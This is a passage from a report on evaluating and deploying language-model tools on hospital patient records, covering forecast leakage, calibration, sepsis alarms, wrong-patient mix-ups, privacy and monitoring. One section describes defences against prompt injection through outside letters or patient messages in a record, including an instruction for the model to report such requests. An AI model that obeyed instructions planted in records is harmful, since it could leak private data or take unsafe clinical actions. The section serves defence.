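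For forecasts of death, the words to look for include "comfort care" and "hospice". Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, forecast death within 90 days from cancer patients' discharge summaries. Of 121 lung cancer patients who went to a hospice, 103 died in that time. Excluding hospice patients lowered the AUROC only from 0.858 to 0.840, because they made up 3.1% of the test records. *Improving Hospital Risk Prediction with Knowledge-Augmented Multimodal EHR Modeling* (2025) found "hospice" in only 0.85% of the notes it used. But most of the highest forecasts may be for hospice patients, whose doctors already expect them to die.

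### Why whole-record prompts leak easily

A statistical model has a fixed list of inputs, so a reviewer can check when staff would have known each one, but a prompt containing the whole record has no such list. One late sentence among Mrs A's 240,000 tokens can reveal the outcome, and a list of banned words won't catch every leak because a language model can understand the sentence in almost any wording. Joining documents also tends to remove the times at which staff saved them. Retrieval can make the problem worse, since a search for passages about bleeding would probably rank the addendum near the top.

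A reviewer should remove final codes and late documents, mask words that reveal the outcome, and run the test again. Reading the full input for the highest-probability forecasts that came true can also expose leaks that nobody thought to search for.

Three other studies, none of them on hospital notes, show how much leakage can raise a score. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested ten models on health survey answers. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026) compared models with and without the measurements that define the disease. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) forecast whether cancer trials would be completed.

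| Information that leaked | Measure | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of patients a trial actually enrolled | AUROC | 0.716 | 0.556 |
| Two survey answers that reflect an existing diagnosis | AUROC | About 0.89 | About 0.84 |
| Measurements that define kidney disease | Accuracy | 98.75–100% | 92.5–97.5% |
| Results not yet in the record (Li and colleagues) | F1 | 0.546 | 0.512 |

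In the survey study, the performance of all ten models fell by almost the same amount, and the drop was far larger than any difference between the models. None of these studies tested a language model on a record as long as Mrs A's. The effect could be larger on a record like hers, because a longer record has more places where a leak can occur.

### Test data the model has already seen

A language model may have been trained on a public dataset. Li and colleagues gave models the first half of 200 MIMIC scan reports and asked them to write the rest. GPT-5.5 reproduced 6.3% of the ten-token sequences in the second halves and Claude Opus 4.8 reproduced 3.2%, while neither matched any in a randomly chosen report. The longest match was 12 tokens, which could be standard wording, so this is only weak evidence of memorisation. *BRIDGE* (2025) ran a similar check on many clinical datasets and found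 a low risk for most, but a higher risk for a few that developers had used in training.

A model can appear to predict an outcome that it actually remembers from its training data. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Claude Opus 5.5 reached an AUROC of 0.883 on 286 cancer trials, while simple models trained on earlier trials reached about 0.61. Claude may have judged the trials better or remembered public reports of how they ended. A hospital can avoid this uncertainty by testing the model on its own private records, preferably from after the model's training data ended.

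### When testing stands in for illness

Doctors order more tests for patients who worry them. A model can learn that someone with six blood tests in a day is in danger without using any of the results. The orders were in the record at prediction time, so this is not leakage, but the forecast may add nothing to what doctors already suspect.

*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites research on 42.9 million hospital stays. In that research, models given only administrative data and logs of staff activity performed almost as well as published models that used full records.

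Epic's first model for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, had an AUROC of 0.62 for all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. Without the predictions that followed the first sign of treatment planning, its AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. A similar test hardly affected the second version, whose AUROC fell from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90 across four health systems. The result also depends on which event is used as the cut-off. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* found that the AUROC fell to 0.75 when only predictions before the first lactate test counted, but stopping at other orders made little or no difference. Yang and colleagues caution that such a test also changes which patients and predictions remain, so the drop does not measure exactly how much the model relied on doctors' suspicions.

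Outcomes are also easier to predict shortly before they happen. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* reports high scores for predictions of death made in the last 48 hours of an intensive care stay, and substantially lower scores for predictions made over the whole stay.

The amount of testing also affects the recorded outcome, since a patient who isn't tested may have no diagnosis. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) compared models trained on recorded diagnoses with models trained on laboratory measurements. Among the 10% of people with the highest scores, the models trained on diagnoses found 26% fewer cases of diabetes, 23% fewer of poor kidney function and 29% fewer of anaemia. A model can therefore agree well with recorded diagnoses while missing the same patients that doctors missed.

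### Checking the probabilities

Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 20% risk of returning to hospital. If the model is well calibrated, about 40 will return. If only 20 return, the predicted risk is twice the observed rate of 10%, an error the AUROC would not reveal. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because the 95% confidence interval for the observed rate runs from about 7% to 15%.

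A reviewer should repeat the comparison at several levels of risk. If the forecasts are too high throughout, a hospital can correct them by shifting their log odds:

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The log odds are −1.39 for a 20% risk and −2.20 for a 10% risk, so the correction subtracts 0.81 from the log odds of every forecast. A 40% forecast becomes 23%, and the order of the patients by predicted risk stays the same. This works only if the error in log odds is about the same size for low and high forecasts.

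Rewording a prompt can worsen a model's calibration. Zhan and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether cancer patients would die within 90 days of discharge. Across 11 types of cancer, an average of 16% did.

| Prompt | Patients predicted to die | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 69% | 0.828 | 46.9% |
| New wording | 36% | 0.858 | 75.1% |
| New wording, with five random patients | 18% | 0.809 | 82.7% |
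| New wording, with five similar patients | 18% | 0.818 | 82.8% |
| No model: predict survival for everyone | 0% | 0.500 | 83.6% |

Adding past patients and their outcomes to the prompt brought the share of predicted deaths close to the true rate, but the model then ranked patients less well. It predicted death more often when more of the example patients had died, even when the researchers had picked those patients at random. Accuracy rose because the model predicted fewer deaths, but it was still lower than it would have been if the model had predicted survival for everyone.

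Examples can also improve the ranking. Zhan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which summaries of five similar patients raised the AUROC of Llama 3 70B from 0.742 to 0.813 for people with glioma, a type of brain tumour. Whether examples help or harm the ranking, a hospital should recheck calibration whenever it changes the prompt's wording, the examples or the model.

### How many alarms are right

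Suppose a hospital uses a model on 1,000 patients, of whom 5% will have the event. The model correctly identifies 80% of the patients who will have the event (its sensitivity) and 90% of those who won't (its specificity).

| | Event | No event |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 |

About 30% of the alarms (40 of 135) are correct. That may be enough to justify a phone call from a nurse, but not a risky treatment. If only 2% of patients have the event, the same model produces 16 true alarms and 98 false ones, so only 14% are correct. Event rates that low are common. Liu and colleagues, for example, put return admissions at 1–2% of emergency discharges.

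Tests of models that update their forecasts during a hospital stay need a stricter way of counting results. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied Epic's second sepsis model, which produces a new score every 15 minutes, in 31,951 hospital stays near Boston.

| Unit of counting | AUROC | False alarms per true alarm |
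|---|---|---|
| One score per stay | 0.86 | 6 |
| Repeated scores during the stay | 0.62 | 24 |

The first method takes the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who develop it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. It therefore ignores earlier false alarms in patients who later develop sepsis. Ward staff couldn't apply it, because they don't know when sepsis will begin. Silencing further alarms for eight hours after each alarm lowered the AUROC to 0.53, because early false alarms suppressed later correct ones. A hospital that reruns a prompt every hour would need the same kind of test.

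### Another hospital or a later year

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested Epic's second sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems. Each system had first tuned the model on its own past patients.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
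| Cut-off score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alarms that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have missed more cases. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model works better on infections patients already have when they arrive than on the more complicated ones that start in hospital. If so, the same software would perform worse at a specialist centre.

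Pooling many studies still leaves uncertainty about how well a model will perform in a new setting. In *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, 22 studies of predictions made more than four hours ahead had a combined AUROC of 0.926, but the 95% prediction interval, the range expected in a new setting, ran from 0.685 to 0.986.

Tuning a model on local data may improve how it ranks patients but leave its probabilities wrong. The intensive care models in *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* ranked patients well after local training, but their probabilities were compressed and shifted.

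To test how well a model will work in later years, researchers train or adjust it on earlier patients and test it on more recent ones. A random split mixes the years and hides any change between them. American hospitals switched to a new set of diagnosis codes in October 2015, so a model trained only on the old codes would have suddenly lost much of its input. Researchers also need to keep all of a patient's admissions on one side of the split, as Turtel and colleagues did, so that the model isn't trained on one admission and tested on another from the same patient.

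### Differences between groups of patients

A good average can hide poor results for one group. Tuttle and colleagues used the same cut-off score for patients of all ages:

| Age | Had sepsis | Cases caught | False alarms among patients without sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35.2% | 0.8% | 0.87 |
| 34–69 | 2.7% | 58.9% | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67.1% | 32.2% | 0.75 |

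Mrs A is 74, and in her age group nearly a third of patients without sepsis set off an alarm. The overall AUROC of 0.86 is much higher than the AUROC for her group, probably because part of it comes from ranking older patients above younger ones. The results for young patients are uncertain because only 54 of them had sepsis, so the 35.2% figure has a margin of error of about 13 points.

Language models can also do worse with older patients. F1 fell with age in all four systems that Li and colleagues tested. Nemotron, a general model, dropped from 0.492 for patients aged 18 to 40 to 0.346 for those over 75. Older patients have more diagnoses, which makes the full list harder to get right. Differences by sex and race were small, but some groups had fewer than 150 visits, too few to rule out a real gap.

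Each patient group needs its own calibration test and AUROC. If doctors test one group less often, its recorded disease rate will be too low, and a model that reproduces this error will look well calibrated against the records. Laboratory tests on a random sample from each group would reveal the problem.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

Suppose the hospital starts using its forecasts, and nurses phone the 200 patients with a 20% risk. Twenty return instead of the expected 40. The forecasts now look twice as high as they should be, as in the calibration example, but they may have been right, and the calls may have prevented half of the returns. If the hospital lowers the forecast to 10%, these patients may fall below the cut-off for a call, and returns will rise again.

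Using a model can also make it look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues used a definition of sepsis that requires an order for a culture and doses of antibiotics. An alarm may prompt a doctor to order both, which can turn a false alarm into a recorded case. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels at all four health systems, so this effect was probably small there.

A silent test avoids both problems. The model runs on current patients, but staff don't see its forecasts until the outcomes are known. Tuttle and colleagues collected their data this way. But silent testing cannot remove the effects of ordinary treatment. If doctors already give extra care to patients like Mrs A, a model trained on past outcomes will predict her risk when she receives that care, so a low forecast is not a reason to withdraw it.

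### What a trial must show

An accurate forecast helps patients only if staff can do something useful with it. A trial therefore has to compare patients' outcomes when staff act on the forecasts with their outcomes when staff don't. No trial published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have made this comparison for a language model's forecasts from patients' records.

The nearest trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested advice from a language model. In 16 Kenyan clinics, researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to use the record system with or without the model's help. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model's help and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which is compatible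 with either a useful benefit or a small harm. The researchers found no sign that the tool was unsafe.

Older kinds of warning system have more encouraging results. *Management and Prediction of Acute Pancreatitis Severity Using AI* describes a meta-analysis in which AI early warnings were associated with fewer deaths in hospital and within 30 days. The studies covered different patients, outcomes and models, so the result only weakly supports any particular tool, and supports a prompted language model even less.

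In a simple trial for patients like Mrs A, a nurse could call a randomly chosen half of those whose forecast is above the cut-off. If the calls reduced returns from 20% to 15%, the trial would need about 900 patients in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

A trial of follow-up calls to high-risk patients could show that the calls help them, but the calls might help other patients just as much. To test the forecast itself, some wards could use the model to choose which patients to call, while others use a simple rule, such as two admissions in the past year. Both groups of wards would make the same number of calls, and the researchers would compare returns to hospital among all discharged patients, whether or not they were called.

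## Wrong patients, private data and untrusted text

The checks on summaries and forecasts don't cover whether everything in Mrs A's record is about her, who will see her private details, or whether someone has put text in the record that could change what the model does. These risks grow with the size of the prompt, because one misfiled, sensitive or untrustworthy document among 400 can cause harm.

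### How two people's data get into one record

Some mix-ups start at registration, when a clerk or a matching program attaches a patient to another person's file. Others happen when a hospital merges two records that seem to belong to one person, or imports records from another hospital. Staff also file documents under the wrong patient. In *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a national survey of Swiss physicians, 65 reports concerned the wrong patient's record. In one case, someone had uploaded a surgical consent form to another patient's file.

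Wrong-patient errors are hard to notice when patients have similar names. *Final-year medical students' reflections on types of significant events in primary care* describes two patients with the same name who attended the same clinic. Only one had schizophrenia, but both had high blood pressure, so a note about blood pressure would look right in either file.

Opening the wrong patient's record can cause severe harm even without a language model. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient in cardiac arrest whom staff allowed to die because they had mistakenly opened another patient's record, which contained a "do not resuscitate" order.

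A model can also mix up two people even when every document is in the right file. Suppose a note in Mrs A's record says, under "Family history", "Mother: breast cancer at 52". If a retrieval program cuts the text after "Mother:", the model receives "breast cancer at 52" with nothing to show whose cancer it was. Newborns are at particular risk because their notes often describe the mother's illnesses and drugs. Weatherford and colleagues cite another case in which a clinician ordered psychiatric drugs for a newborn after confusing him with his mother.

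### How often matching goes wrong

Matching programs compare names, birth dates, addresses and similar details. Bell, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of an XGBoost-based privacy preserving record linkage system*, studied two hospital systems in Los Angeles whose main hospitals are five miles apart. Before an appointment, Epic's Care Everywhere software looks for the patient's records at nearby hospitals. It found a match for 154,276 of 849,157 patients. After checking a sample by hand, the researchers estimated that 639 of the matches joined the records of two different people, though the true number could be from 54 to 3,336.

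Grannis, Williams and colleagues tested two other methods on records from more than 100 sources in Indiana (*Evaluation of real-world referential and probabilistic patient matching*, 2022). The first compared the records with each other, and the second also used outside data such as past names and addresses.

| Study | Method | Matches that were correct | True matches found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell and colleagues | Care Everywhere | 99.6% | 61.5% |
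| Bell and colleagues | Datavant, middle setting | 99.4% | 92.2% |
| Grannis and colleagues | Records only | 99.95% | 63.7% |
| Grannis and colleagues | Records and outside data | 99.96% | 93.5% |

Missed matches, which leave gaps in Mrs A's history, are therefore far more common than false matches, which add a stranger's illnesses to it. But if a summary tool read the imported records of 10,000 patients whom Care Everywhere had matched, about 41 of the summaries would draw on two people's records.

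*Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories* (Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) found that the accuracy behind these averages varied with age, sex, race and ethnicity, and tended to be lower where data were missing. Matches between newborn screening records were less reliable than those in the general Indiana data, probably because newborns have few details to compare.

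Errors inside a single hospital's records are harder to count. Greer (2020), in *Patient Matching Errors and Associated Safety Events*, reported a preliminary error rate of about 1%, or more than 700 patients, at one American institution. That figure doesn't separate mixed records from duplicates, which are less dangerous.

### Why a fluent summary hides the mistake

Suppose a clerk files another woman's diabetes clinic letter in Mrs A's record because the two women share a name and date of birth. A doctor who opens the letter may notice an unfamiliar address or hospital number. A model summarising the record might instead write "74-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation and diabetes, takes apixaban and insulin". That description is medically plausible and fits many women of her age. A claim checker would mark "takes insulin" as supported, because the letter is in the record. If the ward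 then gave Mrs A insulin, her blood sugar could fall dangerously low.

There is little evidence on how well models keep different patients' records separate. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 sets of medical tasks. One set, LongHealth, contains questions about a patient's documents, and a second version adds documents from unrelated patients. The average score appears to have fallen from 0.829 to 0.802 with the extra documents. Large open models scored about 0.87 on these tasks, while the smallest scored between 0.57 and 0.70.

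The drop is small, but the test is easier than Mrs A's case. A model can probably use names to sort the documents of unrelated patients, but not when two women share a name, or when a letter is in the wrong file and the program has removed its heading.

### Keeping patients apart

The program that prepares the prompt should attach the patient's number to every item and reject any item with a different number. It should then look for facts that can't both be true of one person.

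| Check | Example of what it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Patient number on every item | Rows that a faulty program took from another file | A letter that staff filed under the wrong number |
| Name and birth date inside each document | A misfiled letter or scan | Two people who share both |
| Sex | A pregnancy in a man's record | A mix-up between two women |
| Age | A child's growth chart in Mrs A's record | Twins, and others with the same birth date |
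| Blood group | Two results that differ | Patients without two results, and identical twins |

Age is a weak test for wrongly matched records because matching programs already compare birth dates. All 1,173 record pairs that Bell and colleagues reviewed had identical birth dates, including the false matches, some of which paired twins. Blood group is more useful because it is independent of the details used for matching. At typical US frequencies, two unrelated people have different blood groups about 70% of the time. But a bone marrow transplant can change a patient's blood group, so a conflict should be investigated rather than treated as proof of a mix-up.

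Recorded conditions that do not fit a patient's sex have the same limitation. *Navigating electronic health record accuracy by examination of sex incongruent conditions* (Cai, DeBerardinis and colleagues, 2024) examined Americans in a national research programme who had at least one condition specific to men or women. Of these people, 0.86% had a recorded condition that did not fit their sex. Most of them also had conditions that did fit, so their records combined right and wrong entries. Some of these records may have contained another person's data, but a mistyped code would look the same.

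The recorded sex may be wrong. *De-identified Bayesian personal identity matching for privacy-preserving record linkage despite errors* compared databases that held the same people and found that a person's recorded gender differed between databases in 0.33% of cases. Postcodes differed in 31%, perhaps often because people had moved, so flagging every address conflict would raise far too many alarms.

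When a check fails, the program should stop and alert the records staff. If the model were asked to decide which facts belong to Mrs A, its answer could be plausible but wrong. After staff separate the records, they need to delete any summaries, extracted facts and embeddings made from the mixed version. Otherwise, the next summary could again include the stranger's diabetes.

Each prompt should contain only one patient's record. For a ward handover, the program can run the prompt once per patient and use ordinary code to assemble the list. A doctor should also start a new conversation for each patient, so that earlier answers don't remain in the context window. If a forecasting prompt needs past patients as examples, the program should label them clearly and keep them separate from the current record.

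American guidance on record systems used to recommend that doctors have only one patient's record open at a time. Weatherford and colleagues removed that advice from the national guide they revised, because a randomised trial and several other studies found that the limit did not reduce errors. That finding doesn't justify putting several patients in one prompt, because a doctor with four records open can see a name on each screen, and often a photograph, while the text of records joined in a prompt may have neither.

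The sample requests in OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* identify a patient by record number or full name. A record number is safer, especially if it includes a check digit, which is calculated from the other digits and reveals most typing errors. If a name search finds two similar patients, the software should ask the doctor to choose.

Patients can recognise at once that a history belongs to someone else. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors*, surveyed American patients who could read their doctors' notes online. One in five who had read a note reported a mistake, and notes about the wrong patient were among the errors they considered very serious. So if a nurse reads Mrs A the main points of a summary, Mrs A could point out within a minute that she has never taken the insulin it mentions.

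### What a whole-record prompt discloses

To check whether Mrs A takes an anticoagulant, a model needs her prescriptions and a few recent notes. A whole-record prompt also includes everything else she has told her doctors in seven years. Suppose her notes mention depression after her husband died, an abortion in her twenties, and a positive test for an inherited cancer gene in her daughter, who may not be a patient at this hospital. A request for her "past medical history" could move all three from old notes that few people had a reason to open into a summary for a physiotherapist.

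Old psychiatric entries may also be wrong. In *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record*, a Swedish national survey, half of the 3,131 mental health patients said they had found an error in their record. About four in ten of those who found an error or omission did nothing about it. These were the patients' own judgements, but they are a reason to include the date and source when repeating an old psychiatric label.

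An answer that contains no name can still identify a patient through an unusual combination of details, and *MedPriv-Bench* (2026) examines such answers. A rare diagnosis, an age and the month of an operation may be enough for a neighbour or colleague to recognise the patient.

The privacy rule under HIPAA, a US federal law, requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to use, request and disclose only the "minimum necessary" information. The rule exempts disclosures to health care providers, and requests by them, for treatment, but hospitals must still limit their own staff's access by role. Where the standard applies, a hospital may use an entire medical record only if it can specifically justify needing all of it. A hospital would struggle to justify a billing tool that sends the whole record with every question.

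The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has a similar principle, data minimisation, with no general exception for treatment. A hospital may process only the personal data that are adequate, relevant and necessary for a stated purpose. Neither law bans putting a whole record into a prompt. Doing so may be justified to find out whether Mrs A has ever had a heart attack, but not to answer the question about her anticoagulant.

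Selecting only the text relevant to the question therefore protects privacy as well as saving money. But a filter that removed every psychiatric entry could be dangerous. If Mrs A took lithium for bipolar disorder, her doctors would need to know, because the kidneys clear lithium and, with her creatinine level, it could build up to a toxic level. A safer filter would keep all current drugs and allergies, and leave out the history behind them unless the question requires it.

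Access controls determine which records a doctor may open, but not how much of a record goes into a prompt. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) announced a connection to Epic records with role-based access and audit logs. OpenAI leaves the user to decide how much to include, and advises using only the information that the task needs. Running the model inside the hospital's own network, as Yuksel (2025) describes at a European university hospital, keeps the text away from outside companies but doesn't change what a summary reveals to its readers. Stored prompts also need protection, since each one may be a copy of the record.

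### Whether a model can reveal the patients it learned from

Sending Mrs A's record in a prompt would permanently teach a model about her only if the provider kept the text and trained the model on it, which the hospital's contract should forbid. The risk is more direct when developers deliberately train a model on patient records, because someone might later extract one person's details from it.

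Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, tested this on EHRMamba2, a model trained on coded records from MIMIC-IV. They gave the model part of a patient's record, without any codes directly related to a sensitive diagnosis, and had it generate many continuations. They flagged the patient if the diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of the continuations.

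| Information in the prompt | Infectious disease: AUROC (flagged) | Substance abuse: AUROC (flagged) | Mental health: AUROC (flagged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | 0.548 (0) | 0.622 (0) | 0.604 (0) |
| First 10 codes | 0.672 (6) | 0.706 (49) | 0.669 (8) |
| First 50 codes | 0.742 (23) | 0.751 (162) | 0.724 (202) |

Knowing only a patient's age revealed almost nothing. With 50 codes from the patient's record, 72% of the mental health flags were correct, but they covered only 11% of the patients with such a diagnosis. Someone who has those 50 codes already knows a great deal about the patient.

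The rise in AUROC does not prove that the model memorised anyone, because a model that has learned general medicine will also guess better when it has more history. For example, the tested model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of one type of immune cell, as a doctor might. More worryingly, it predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its continuations of a prompt describing a 48-year-old with a history of falls. Tonekaboni and colleagues saw no relevant clue in that prompt, although heavy drinking is a common cause of falls.

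To distinguish memorisation from inference, the researchers changed the patient's age and repeated the test. If a small change makes the prediction disappear, the model has probably memorised that individual. In two examples, predictions stayed similar at nearby ages, which suggests the model was relying on general patterns. The model's outputs also did not reliably show whether a patient had been in the training data. Prompts with very rare codes produced two cases of concern, but in both the code itself strongly implied the sensitive diagnosis.

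These results are reassuring about one model trained on codes, but they are weaker evidence about a language model fine-tuned on notes, because such a model could repeat a name or a whole sentence. Tonekaboni and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to extract personal details from a model trained on clinical text. Simple methods failed, but stronger ones might work. Li and colleagues found only weak signs of memorised scan reports, but add that such tests can't rule out that a model was influenced by text it doesn't reproduce word for word. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own notes should therefore protect the model as carefully as the notes, and test it for memorised text before sharing it.

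### Text that the hospital did not write

Patient records include letters from other clinics, scanned forms and messages from patients. A model can treat text in any of these as an instruction. This differs from accepting a false clinical statement because it can affect the model's actions as well as its answers.

The program should treat the whole record as data. It can keep the hospital's instructions in a separate part of the prompt, mark where the record begins and ends, and label outside documents and patient messages. The hospital can also instruct the model to report any request in the record instead of carrying it out. These steps reduce the risk but don't remove it, because the model still processes the instructions and the record together.

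Limits on what the tool can do are more dependable, since they work even if the model makes the wrong choice. OpenAI describes its Epic plugin as read-only. It can't change records, place orders, message patients or override a doctor's permissions. A model with this access could still write a misleading summary, but it couldn't prescribe drugs.

A hospital has to consider every system the assistant can reach. OpenAI also offers connections to Slack, Google Drive and other business software. If the assistant could read Mrs A's record and post to one of these in the same conversation, private details might leave the record system even though the Epic connection is read-only. While a patient's record is in the prompt, the simplest protection is to switch off any tool that can send information elsewhere.

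If a hospital lets a tool propose orders or messages, a person should approve each one before it takes effect. Ordinary software, not the model, should show the exact action, the patient's name and birth date, and the passage that prompted it. Staff who have to approve dozens of requests an hour will probably stop reading them, so the hospital should let the tool open notes without approval and require it only for orders, messages and changes to the record.

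## Putting a tool into use and watching it

A tool that passes its tests can still fail later, because staff ask questions that nobody tested, suppliers replace the model, and the record format changes. Before launch, a hospital has to decide which uses to allow, who will check the output, and what result would make it switch the tool off.

### Choosing the uses

Stanford uses ChatEHR in two ways. Automations run a fixed prompt on a fixed selection of data, for example to find people who could move to a unit for less ill patients. A chat window lets clinicians ask anything about the patient whose record is open.

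Staff can test an automation in advance against answers clinicians have agreed on, but they can't test the chat window this way because nobody knows what users will ask. Shah and colleagues sorted users' questions into 849 types of task. Only 10 of the 20 most common types matched a task in MedHELM, the collection of medical tests that had helped Stanford choose its models.

A good result on one task may not carry over to another. In Stanford's first pilots, about two-thirds of summaries for an ear, nose and throat clinic were usable, compared with one in eight summaries of a nurse's shift. A hospital should therefore approve each use separately. For Mrs A, a summary before a routine clinic visit is a sensible first use because her doctor has time to check it. A summary for the emergency department should come later.

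### Stanford's ChatEHR

When a clinician asks a question, ChatEHR collects the patient's notes, orders, test results and records from other hospitals. Most are in FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data. The longest timelines reach 20 million tokens, and the software chooses a model according to the length of the text. Most answers arrive within 20 seconds, but large records can take 50, mainly because they take time to assemble.

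Stanford approves AI tools through a process it set up in 2023. Staff sort each proposal by risk, assess whether the tool is fair, useful and reliable, and plan how to monitor it. Some proposals also need an ethics review. The chat window began with 15 users in January 2025 and had about 150 by June. Hospital leaders saw the pilot's error figures in August and approved a wider launch. On 9 September, Stanford opened the tool to about 7,000 physicians and other senior clinicians, who first had to watch a training video.

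About 1,075 people had completed the training when Shah and colleagues wrote their paper, and roughly 100 used the tool each day. Between the launch and 1 December, users held 16,427 conversations and received 23,633 replies. The paper's headline figure of 23,000 "sessions" seems to count replies. Summaries were the most common request, at about 30%.

To estimate the error rate, Stanford adapted the VeriFact method, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge.

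| | Pilot, July 2025 | After launch, September–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | 447 | 719 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Summaries with at most one unsupported claim | 44% | 50% |

Errors did not become more common as use spread, which is reassuring. But this method can't detect omissions, and Shah and colleagues do not report how often clinicians agreed with Gemini's judgements. The figures also can't be compared with the error rate for Epic's tool, because that rate is a share of claims. A manual review of the pilot's errors found many of the kinds that could affect Mrs A: events in the wrong order, confused laboratory values, and actions credited to the wrong person.

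The savings are less certain than the usage. Stanford values the chat window at $2.2 million a year, assuming that each question saves ten minutes, but nobody measured the time saved. If each question saved 3.6 minutes, as each task did in Duke's trial of Scout, the figure would be about $0.8 million. The model costs about $0.16 per question.

### What to show and what to log

ChatEHR's instructions require the model to point out when an answer may lie outside the period the user selected. It is safer for ordinary software to print the limits of the search above every summary, because a model may forget to mention them. If a tool read only Mrs A's latest 50,000 tokens, the screen could show this:

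```
Read: 83 of 400 notes, 30 April 2025 to 30 November 2026
Not read: 317 older notes, scanned documents, other hospitals' records
Laboratory results and prescriptions: complete since March 2019
```

Her doctor would then know that a summary that doesn't mention bleeding is only weak evidence that she never bled. ChatEHR launched without links from its statements to their sources, though Stanford plans to add them.

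For every request, the hospital should log the user, the patient, the question, the exact versions of the notes sent, the prompt, the model's version and the answer. If an answer omits a bleed, staff without a record of the notes sent couldn't tell whether the model left it out or never received it. The log should also record which sources the user opened and what the user changed.

A Medicare pilot called WISeR, in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatment in advance, shows why it is useful to record reviewers' decisions. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and that approvals rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The system may leave doubtful cases to people on purpose, so this share isn't an error rate,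 but only a log of both the AI's and the clinicians' decisions can show how much the review matters.

### Who checks the output

Most hospitals make the clinician who uses a summary responsible for checking it. This makes sense because the clinician can ask the patient, may remember facts that were never recorded, and is accountable for the treatment. Duke's participants checked their work and still finished faster than without the tool.

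This check may be unreliable because doing it thoroughly can take as much time as the tool saves. Suppose a summary saves ten minutes of reading and makes 40 claims. If a doctor needs 15 seconds to open and read the source of each claim, checking them all takes ten minutes. The doctor is therefore likely to check only a few, and perhaps fewer each month. Shah and colleagues warn that people may check less as they get used to AI text, and recommend tracking how often users open the source documents.

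A practical compromise is to divide the checking between the doctor and other clinicians. The doctor checks the claims that could change today's treatment, such as Mrs A's anticoagulant, her latest creatinine and any cancer diagnosis. Eight such checks would take two minutes. Other clinicians have time set aside to check whole summaries, chosen at random, and look for omissions. Anything that enters the permanent record or goes to a patient needs approval from a named clinician, because later readers will assume someone has verified it.

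### Why voluntary feedback is not enough

Adoption was also rapid at the university hospital in Belgium that runs an assistant on its own computers. The assistant uses Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and retrieves passages from patient records, hospital documents and medical literature. In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians held 482 conversations with it, and 64% of them used it daily. The hospital then offered it to all staff, and 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations over the next five months.

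That is about 17 conversations per person in the pilot month and 3 per person per month afterwards, although some people probably joined late. Pilot users tend to be enthusiasts, so their habits are a poor guide to later use. Yuksel also reports that the volume of feedback fell after the pilot, and concludes that hospitals need automated monitoring as well.

Only about 5% of ChatEHR's users give feedback. For summaries of a patient's history, 72.6% of the ratings were positive, but the automatic check found an average of more than two unsupported claims per summary. Users may have missed those claims or thought them harmless. A fall in complaints could mean that the tool has improved, that people have stopped reporting errors, or that they have stopped looking for them. Hospitals should investigate every complaint but estimate the error rate from a random sample.

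### Watching for change

Stanford keeps a set of test cases with agreed answers for each automation and reruns them whenever the supplier updates or withdraws a model. Staff also extract some of the same patients' records again and compare them with the originals. This can reveal that a type of note has stopped reaching the model, which might otherwise look like a run of bad summaries.

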